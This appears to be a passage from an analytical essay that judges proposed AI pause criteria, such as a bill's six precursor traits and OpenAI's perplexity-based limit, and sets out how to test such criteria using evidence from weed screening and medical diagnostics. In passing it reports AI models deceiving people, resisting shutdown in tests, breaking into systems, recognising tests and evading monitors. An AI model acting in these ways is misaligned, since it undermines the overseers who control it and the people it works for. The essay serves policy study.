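| Trait | Does a frontier model of 2026 have it? | An older or narrow system that arguably has it | What readers could disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Parts of the work, yes | Programs from the late 2010s that design neural networks | How much of the work, and how much faster |
| Hacks into computers | Yes | Mayhem, which found and exploited software flaws unaided in a 2016 contest | Whether hacking in a contest counts |
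| Helps design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Probably | Drug-discovery software that proposed nerve agents in a 2022 experiment | How much help, and to whom |
| Deceives humans | Yes | Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed professionals in 2019 | Whether deceiving on request counts |
| Modifies its own functions | Unclear | A spam filter that learns from each message | What counts as a function |
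| Resists shutdown (probably the sixth) | Sometimes, in tests | None obvious | Whether one failure in many trials is enough |

Hacking is the trait readers would most easily agree that today's AI has, at least in frontier models. Astra broke into a well-defended browser, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Whether today's AI meets the AI research criterion depends almost entirely on what "automate" and "greatly accelerate" mean. If automating any part of the work is enough, every current coding assistant qualifies. In September, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself, according to disclosures from leading laboratories. But if AI must automate the whole process, Google's finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration suggests that its models don't qualify.

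The word "greatly" is no easier to apply. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If more than half of the extra speed came from AI, progress without it would have been less than 1.5 times as fast as before, so AI would have raised the current rate by more than a third (2/1.5 is about 1.33). One reader might call that a great acceleration, while another might require a doubling, as Anthropic's own threshold does.

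The evidence on weapons could also support either conclusion. OpenAI treats its recent models as able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, but the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices. All the leading models have this ability if it counts as present until someone rules it out, but perhaps none do if someone has to measure the benefit first.

The ability to deceive is an even broader criterion, because it comes with understanding what people believe. A model that can write a detective story can mislead a reader. A narrower criterion, such as whether a model deceives its own developers without being asked to, would separate models better, but testers would have to measure how inclined a model is to deceive, which is difficult when the model can recognise tests.

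The self-modification criterion may misclassify even simple systems. A learning spam filter keeps adjusting its own parameters, while a frontier model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Interpreted narrowly, the criterion could therefore ban the spam filter and allow the frontier model. A broader interpretation would also cover an AI agent that rewrites its own instructions or helps to train its successor.

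The phrase "could lead to" might widen the list or narrow it. If the phrase alone defines precursors and the six traits are only examples, almost any improvement counts, including a longer memory or better mathematics. If it is an extra condition on each listed trait, Pluribus would be exempt, because bluffing at poker isn't going to lead to superintelligence.

### When one trait is enough

Suppose that each trait wrongly flags some share *f* of benign systems, and that the errors are independent. A benign system escapes only if all six traits clear it:

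$$\text{specificity}=(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_6).$$

If every *f* is 20%, specificity is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%, so the rule flags about 74% of benign systems, although each trait alone flags only 20%. To keep the total at 10%, each trait could wrongly flag no more than about 1.7% of benign systems.

Adding traits also catches more of the dangerous systems. Suppose each trait appears in half of them, again independently. The next table shows the results for rules that require one, two or three traits. All of its assumptions are invented.

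| Traits needed for a flag | Dangerous systems flagged | Benign systems flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98% | 74% | 1.3 |
| Two | 89% | 34% | 2.6 |
| Three | 66% | 10% | 6.6 |

A single trait would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so a flag that any one of the six traits can trigger is less informative than a check for one trait. The list is good at ruling danger out, because finding none of the six traits would lower the odds that a system is dangerous by a factor of about 17.

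Requiring three traits would make flags far more informative, but the traits are separate dangers, so the rule would miss some dangerous models. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if it can't hack or speed up research. Tightening the definition of each trait would help more than requiring several of them.

The errors are probably not independent, because several of these abilities tend to improve together as models become more capable. If all six traits wrongly flagged the same systems, the total would stay at 20%. If they overlapped as little as possible, the six could flag every benign system. A case in between is more realistic. Suppose that a quarter of benign systems are highly capable, and that each trait wrongly flags 65% of these but only 5% of the simpler ones, with errors independent within each group. Each trait still wrongly flags 20%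 of benign systems overall, but the any-one-of-six rule flags about 45% of them, compared with 74% if all the errors were independent.

But that improvement comes entirely from the simpler systems, since the rule flags 26% of those and 99.8% of the highly capable ones. Correlation therefore makes the list look better on a reference set full of spam filters and poker programs, but the list is still almost useless for deciding which frontier models are dangerous.

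### If today's models are the target

Schlangen's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. The sponsors' own press release says that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, and a system needs only one of them to be banned. Schlangen objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, even if they have done no harm.

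This reading of the bill is persuasive, but it counts against the bill only if today's models should stay legal, which the sponsors don't accept. When announcing the bill, Sanders said he wanted to "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI", and he later compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, where "you hit the brakes". If so, the bill's purpose would be to stop the current generation of models, and a list that excluded them would fail to do that.

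The sponsors also have evidence about existing models. Their announcement emphasizes the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover, and earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if they couldn't operate safely. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Someone who agrees with Scholz will think that few of the frontier models the bill covers are benign.

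Both sides tend to conflate whether the traits separate dangerous systems from benign ones with whether the ban is a good idea. If every frontier model has a listed trait, supporters can't use the list to show that the odds of disaster are high enough to justify a ban. They need other evidence, such as the break-ins.

The bill's compute threshold would be a simpler way to stop the current generation of models, since it would flag most of the same ones and leave much less room for dispute. The ban on precursor traits reaches further and is permanent, whereas the pause on large models ends when the new department is ready. A company whose model can deceive people therefore couldn't resume work on it without removing that ability. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Companies can train a model to be less inclined to deceive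 or hack, but removing the ability itself without damaging much else would be far harder.

The bill may also cover more than its sponsors intend. Casar said it wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". But the drug-discovery software in the table could propose nerve agents because it could predict which molecules are toxic, which its developers needed to know to make safe medicines. Applying the traits only to systems above the compute threshold would exempt most such software, along with the poker program and the spam filter, but it would also exempt small models that are dangerous.

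Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. That would avoid the problem of combining six traits. But when asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. The scope of a ban on that alone would depend entirely on how lawmakers defined it. Even some groups that worry about superintelligence want more precision or caution. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, for example, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

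### A limit without a number

On 30 November 2026 Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed limits of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

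Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They do suggest a measure, perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". If a model gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then

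$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

Prediction error is one link closer to risk than training compute in Heim and Koessler's chain, so its correlation with risk in their illustration would be 0.64, compared with about 0.5 for compute. Measuring it would also identify models that reach the same performance with less compute. But it is still a measure of general ability, so it would do little to separate dangerous models from equally capable harmless ones.

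Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By that measure, AI had overtaken people before ChatGPT existed. A limit defined relative to human intelligence would therefore need a way to convert perplexity into the kind of intelligence that matters for control.

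The bill and the essay have nearly opposite weaknesses. People can disagree about whether a model "greatly accelerates" research, but anyone who measures its perplexity on the same text should get the same result. Until someone chooses a perplexity cut-off, though, we can't calculate how many benign models the proposed limit would stop. Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is closer to the danger they fear, but they would also need to specify how often a model may evade its monitors before it fails the test.

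Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the essay, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is nearly right if each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient. Altman, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, said the limits can rise "as confidence in safety measures increases", and a company can become more confident without improving its safety measures. The criticism is too harsh if somebody independent decides, because a limit that rises only with their approval can still hold a company back.

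On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a numerical rule, under which the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The rule applies to every new frontier model, so it doesn't require a test for danger, and a two-week delay is short enough to justify even if the odds of disaster are low. Whether the delay prevents anything depends on what Anthropic's staff can discover about the model in that time.

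## How could a pause criterion be tested before it is adopted?

Before Australian officials let a new plant species into the country, they answer 49 questions about its biology, ecology and undesirable traits. They admit a plant that scores below 1, reject one that scores above 6, and study the rest further. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites an estimate that this screening will save up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years. The questionnaire works much like a pause criterion, and biologists can test it because people have already moved thousands of species between continents and know which ones became pests.

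In *Weed Risk Assessment for Aquatic Plants*, Gordon, Gantz and colleagues (2012) ran such a test for the United States. They adapted a New Zealand questionnaire for water plants into 38 questions whose answers add up to a score. They looked for every foreign water plant that had been in the country for at least 30 years, and found 130. Of these, 39 had done documented ecological damage, 31 had spread without known damage, and 60 had never established themselves outside cultivation. Three plants had too little data to score. Among the rest, a cut-off of 40 points flagged 33 of the 39 damaging species and 6 of the other 88, so damaging species were about 12 times as likely to be flagged (a likelihood ratio of about 12).

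Even in this field, researchers rarely evaluate how well the different screening methods work, according to *Weed risk assessment* (2012), a critical review.

A government could test a pause criterion in much the same way, and medicine has checklists for this kind of study. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that researchers should report when they measure a test's accuracy. QUADAS-2, a 2011 tool, helps readers judge whether bias came from how patients were chosen, how the test was read, how researchers established who was ill, or the study's timing and any missing patients.

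### Fixing the words and the consequence

Testers should first write down the exact question and what a "yes" will trigger. Gekker and colleagues recommend identifying the decision before designing an AI evaluation, and agreeing on thresholds during the design rather than debating them during the evaluation. Once the evaluation is under way, a company or a campaign group knows which reading of the threshold would suit it.

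The consequence also determines how good the criterion has to be. The cost-ratio rule sets the pass mark. In the earlier example, where a needless pause did a tenth as much harm as a necessary one prevented, the pass mark was a likelihood ratio of about 10. The testers should publish the pass mark before they see any results.

They can then find out whether people understand the question. The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on a system's purpose, not on how much compute went into it. The category includes many systems used in hiring and law enforcement, and some "safety components" of products and infrastructure. appliedAI is a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. In March 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, appliedAI's study *AI Act* (2023) applied the draft rules to 106 AI systems for ordinary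 company tasks such as accounting, hiring and logistics.

| Verdict | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The share of high-risk systems could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%. appliedAI thought companies would tend to treat systems whose classification was unclear as high-risk, but its discussions with European officials suggested that most of these systems could count as low-risk.

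The rules worked well where the draft named a use clearly. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk. Elsewhere, some system descriptions were too short to classify, but often the draft's wording was unclear. For example, one system uses cameras on bridges to look for damage on passing trains. The cameras aren't part of the train, so they may not be a safety component, but if they miss damage, it could get worse.

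The final law kept that term. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched 11 employees of a large industrial company classify AI systems under the final text, then had 67 others do so alone. People in the observed sessions struggled with the terms "safety component" and even "AI system". Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Several people also misread the question about prohibited uses, which asks what a system is intended to do. They considered how somebody might misuse it and often reached the wrong verdict. Many proposed pause criteria contain the word "could", which invites the same confusion.

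In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). That was nearly two years after the Act came into force and more than three years after appliedAI listed the unclear terms.

A criterion needs to be tested again if its wording changes. For example, the public *Risk Classification Database* from appliedAI Institute for Europe warns that its 2023 classifications don't account for a filter in the final law that affects which systems count as high-risk.

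### Labelling the cases without using the criterion

Testers need a definition of "dangerous technology" based on what happened, such as "has killed at least 100,000 people". If they define it as a technology that could outmatch us, the criterion "Could this technology outmatch us?" will get a perfect score only because it repeats the definition. The definition based on deaths covers asbestos and nuclear weapons, and also the car. Someone who thinks the car's benefits should count will prefer a definition based on net harm. Either can work if the testers choose it before anyone scores a case.

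A follow-up to the 2023 study shows how the labels used to test a classifier can depend on the classifier itself. In appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, five language models voted on the risk class of AI products from 628 German start-ups, and two human reviewers then checked the verdicts. The institute judged the models against the reviewers' final labels. The models had flagged all 142 companies labelled high-risk and 55 of the 417 others, which implies a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 87%.

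But the reviewers saw the models' verdict before giving their own, and that verdict stood unless a reviewer objected. If the models cleared a high-risk company and neither reviewer noticed, the mistake was recorded as a correct result. The perfect sensitivity may be due in large part to this procedure. The institute says it chose not to use stronger methods because it wanted an exploratory map, not regulatory certification.

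It also left out 69 companies that nobody could classify. Under STARD, researchers should report how they handled missing results, because leaving them out can change the answer. The share of high-risk companies is 25% without the 69, 23% if none of them is high-risk, and 34% if all of them are.

Disputed labels need similar treatment. About a third of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner sorted remained undecided, and a reference set for technologies would probably have many undecided cases too. The testers can calculate the scores twice, first counting the disputed cases as dangerous and then as benign. Gordon and colleagues did this with the 31 plants that had spread without known damage. The choice made little difference to the area under the ROC curve, which was 0.93 when those plants counted as invaders and 0.96 when they didn't.

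### Choosing technologies and hiding their endings

Gordon and colleagues avoided picking convenient examples by taking every plant that met a fixed rule. There is no complete list of technologies, but testers could draw the benign ones at random from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a museum's catalogue of inventions. Most would be technologies that nobody ever feared. The test set should include them because a pause law would apply to them too, and because without them testers couldn't estimate how often the criterion flags harmless technologies in general. The set also needs harmless technologies that once frightened people, since these are harder to recognize as harmless, as the cancer tests showed.

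Somebody then writes a case file for each technology, containing only what people knew when it first went on sale. A file on CFCs dated 1930 would describe a stable gas that doesn't burn or poison anyone, and wouldn't mention ozone.

This rule guards against hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers he told how the war had ended judged that outcome more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Similarly, someone who knows about the ozone hole will find it obvious that a very stable gas should have worried people.

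Hindsight can bias the person who writes a technology's file as well as the person who reads it. A writer who knows about the ozone hole will mention that CFCs are stable, but may not think to mention that a harmless gas is also stable. Using the same headings for every technology helps.

STARD covers whether the people who read a test were masked, meaning they didn't know who was ill. Testers can mask raters by removing names and dates from the files on each technology, but many raters will still recognise nuclear weapons. The testers can ask each rater to guess the technology, then compare verdicts on the files that raters recognised with verdicts on the rest. They can also include obscure technologies, which raters are less likely to recognise. Language models would be cheap raters, but their training data contains the outcomes, so they are even harder to mask.

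Gordon and colleagues scored the 127 plants without using field observations from the United States, because an official deciding whether to admit a plant wouldn't have any. They relaxed this rule for a final check on 20 other species, which made that check easier than the decision the questionnaire is meant for.

#### Checking only what was flagged

Investigators tend to look for harm where a test has flagged it, a problem doctors call verification bias. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and that a criterion flags 10 of them along with 98 benign ones. Its true sensitivity is 50% and its specificity 90%. Investigators then study every flagged technology but only a fifth of the rest. They find the 10 flagged dangers and just 2 of the 10 that the criterion missed, so its sensitivity seems to be 10/12, or 83%. If they leave the technologies they didn't study out of the calculation,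 its specificity seems to be only 64%.

The remedy is to study flagged and unflagged technologies equally hard, or to label them all before anyone applies the criterion.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two raters apply one criterion to 50 technologies, 10 dangerous and 40 benign. Half of the benign ones once frightened well-informed people.

| | Dangerous (10) | Benign, once feared (20) | Benign, never feared (20) |
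|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag it | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Only rater A flags it | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Only rater B flags it | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither flags it | 0 | 5 | 19 |

The raters agree on 42 of the 50 technologies, or 84%, but some of that would happen by chance. Rater A flags 48% of the technologies and rater B flags 40%. If they answered independently at those rates, they would agree on 0.48 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.60 = 50.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, removes this part:

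$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}=\frac{0.84-0.504}{1-0.504}\approx 0.68.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For comparison, *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* checked 74 ultrasound studies against the STARD list and reported a kappa of 0.54, which it called moderate. Its raters only had to decide whether an article contained certain information.

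The 0.68 figure makes the criterion look better than it is. The two raters agree almost perfectly about the dangerous technologies and the ones that never frightened anyone, but they agree on only 12 of the 20 benign technologies that people once feared, where kappa is about 0.22. The criterion therefore gives them little help with the cases that people would argue about.

A third rater now settles the eight disagreements and flags four of them.

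| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 10 of 10 (100%) | 69% to 100% |
| Specificity, all benign | 28 of 40 (70%) | 53% to 83% |
| Specificity, once feared | 9 of 20 (45%) | 23% to 68% |
| Specificity, never feared | 19 of 20 (95%) | 75% to 100% |

A perfect score on ten dangerous technologies is weaker evidence than it looks. The lower end of the interval is the sensitivity *s* at which ten flags out of ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

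$$s^{10}=0.025, \qquad s=0.025^{1/10}\approx 0.69.$$

The criterion might therefore miss three in ten dangerous technologies. To raise the lower end of the interval to 90%, it would have to flag about 36 dangerous technologies without missing any, and finding 36 that everyone accepts as dangerous would be hard. Benign technologies are easier to find, and if 400 were tested and specificity stayed at 70%, its interval would narrow to about 65% to 74%.

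The likelihood ratio of a flag is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. If the pass mark was 10, the criterion fails, and the small sample doesn't explain the failure, because even the favourable ends of both intervals give a ratio of only about 6. As with the Ames test, the result depends on the comparison group. The ratio is 20 against technologies nobody feared and 1.8 against those people feared.

In this set, 10 of the 22 flagged technologies (45%) are dangerous. That percentage shouldn't be among the main results, because it depends on the testers' decision to make a fifth of the set dangerous. If 1% of all technologies were dangerous, only about 3% of flagged technologies would be. Lonsdale (2010) raised this base-rate problem for weed screening. Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know the true mix of imported plants, and reported the area under the ROC curve because it doesn't depend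 on the mix.

#### Cases the authors haven't seen

People who write a criterion usually have the famous disasters in mind, and they will be tempted to adjust the wording when it fails on one of them. Each adjustment improves the criterion's score on those technologies, but not necessarily on others. The testers should therefore hold back some of the cases, perhaps a third, until the wording is final.

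Gordon and colleagues used the 20 extra species for this purpose, half of them damaging. Their cut-off of 40 flagged 8 of the 10 damaging plants and none of the others. A cut-off of 31 would have flagged all ten and wrongly flagged one other, but anyone who switches to 31 because of this result would need another 20 plants to test it on. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for 8 out of 10 runs from about 44% to 97%.

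The testers should publish the case files and each rater's verdicts along with the scores. *Beyond protocols* (Vanderhoeven, Branquart and colleagues, 2017) lists poor transparency among the shortcomings of expert-based risk analysis for invasive species. A checklist isn't enough to fix this. The ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items on the STARD checklist, although versions of it had been available for years.

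### Screening for dangers that nobody has found

A pause criterion is often supposed to catch a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet. Chemists have tried to do this for pollution. MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*, considered substances that could damage the systems that keep the Earth habitable. A chemical is such a threat, in their account, if it meets three conditions at once:

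- It disrupts a vital Earth system in a way that nobody knows about.
- Nobody discovers the effect until it is a global problem.
- The effect isn't readily reversible.

CFCs met all three conditions. But nobody can check a new chemical for an effect that is by definition unknown, so MacLeod and colleagues imagined how a chemical might come to meet each condition and described the properties it would need. For example, a gas that lasts for decades and spreads through the whole atmosphere could be everywhere before anyone noticed a problem. The hardest part was predicting which chemicals have an unknown effect. They concluded that the best available strategy was to rank chemicals by such properties while continuing to study Earth systems.

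Chemists have since turned some of these profiles into scores and applied them to 8,648 industrial chemicals. For two of the profiles, they multiplied each chemical's estimated persistence by the distance it would travel in air or in water. They also included two older profiles from existing chemicals law. They ranked the results against 148 well-studied contaminants. In total, 577 chemicals (7%) scored above 90 out of 100 on at least one of the four profiles. One of these, a chemical relative of the original CFC refrigerants, is being phased out under the Montreal Protocol. Sorbitol, a sweetener, scored zero on all four.

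These spot checks are encouraging, since the screen used no information about ozone. But they don't give error rates, because the chemists used the 148 contaminants as a basis for comparison and didn't sort them into threats to the planet and chemicals that are harmless at that scale. The chemists also knew about CFCs and ozone when they designed the method, which makes a similar refrigerant an easy success. And the scores leave out how much of each chemical people release, so one made only in laboratories can rank as high as one that factories make by the tonne.

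The planetary criteria can be tested on a substance whose outcome is still unknown. Arp (2024) argued that trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a persistent chemical that forms when various other fluorinated chemicals break down, meets them. Exposure to TFA is rising across the planet, and Arp thinks it could irreversibly damage vital Earth systems. Because no one has observed such damage, hindsight can't have influenced this judgment, which makes it a useful test, though the answer may take decades.

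### Control cases and sealed forecasts for AI

Some AI systems would make good test cases of harmless technology. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and other abusive text. It released the full model that November, and no disaster followed. A case file limited to what was known in early 2019 would be easy to write, and the letter's question about propaganda would probably flag GPT-2.

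Narrow systems could also serve as control cases. Chess programs have outplayed every human for about two decades, and translation software has more users than most frontier models. A criterion that flags them measures something other than danger, such as superhuman skill or wide use. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are harder tests because they are general-purpose models that many people have used for years.

"Harmless" here can only mean that no catastrophe followed, since people have used all these language models for fraud and spam. The testers should also count families of models rather than versions, because versions of one model aren't independent cases: if the criterion wrongly flags one, it will probably flag the rest.

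For new models, the best protection against hindsight is to record a verdict before release. The testers apply the criterion, estimate the probability of a specified kind of incident within, say, a year, and publish the verdict and the probability with a date. They can later score these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the incident happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

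Suppose that serious security incidents follow 4 of 40 model releases. A forecaster who always predicted 10% would have a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Now suppose the criterion flagged eight models, including three of the four that caused incidents. If its users had forecast 30% for flagged models and 5% for the others, they would score about 0.07. A fairer comparison would be with a forecaster who uses only general benchmark scores.

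The period before adoption is especially useful for testing a pause criterion because a flag doesn't yet trigger safeguards. After adoption, those safeguards could prevent a dangerous model from causing harm, which would make the flag look like a false positive. The test relies on keeping verdicts sealed, but a tester who becomes seriously alarmed about a model can't ethically do that.

### When there are no dangerous cases

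The strongest objection to testing a criterion on past technologies is that an unprecedented danger has no past cases to test against. No AI system has taken control of a civilisation, and a criterion that correctly identifies asbestos or nuclear weapons as dangerous may not work for AI.

Plant scientists have faced a smaller version of this problem. *Applying a weed risk assessment approach to GM crops* explains that risk assessments for genetically modified plants are hard to validate because regulators have assessed so few of them. It proposes using a weed questionnaire that biologists have already checked against experience. This is reasonable if modified plants would become weeds in the same ways as other plants, such as by spreading their seeds widely or resisting control.

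The weed questionnaires include questions about whether a plant has invaded other places. That advantage doesn't transfer to AI, because a newly developed model has no record elsewhere. Lonsdale wrote that judging a species with no history as a weed requires an understanding of what makes species invasive, which "still eludes us".

The objection is right about sensitivity, but specificity can be measured from benign cases alone, and AI has plenty of those. Specificity also limits the likelihood ratio, as it did for compute thresholds. A criterion that flags 30% of benign systems can't have a ratio above 3.3, however well it would detect a takeover. If it flags 80% of them, the limit is 1.25. A government can therefore reject a criterion as uninformative without having seen an example of the danger, though it might still pause AI because the stakes are so high.

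Testing a criterion on benign systems measures only its false positives. If it clears all 40 benign systems in a test, its true false-positive rate is probably below 9%, but it might also miss every dangerous system, since a criterion that never flags anything would also clear all 40. The orangutan question clears printing presses, chess programs and probably GPT-2, but those results don't show whether it would flag a dangerous system.

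The benign cases also go out of date. A criterion might clear every model from 2023 and flag every model from 2027, and nobody could tell at the time whether it was responding to greater danger or only to the usual rise in general ability. Testers would have to add newer models to the reference set as people gain experience with them, but the set would always lag a year or two behind the models that worry people most.
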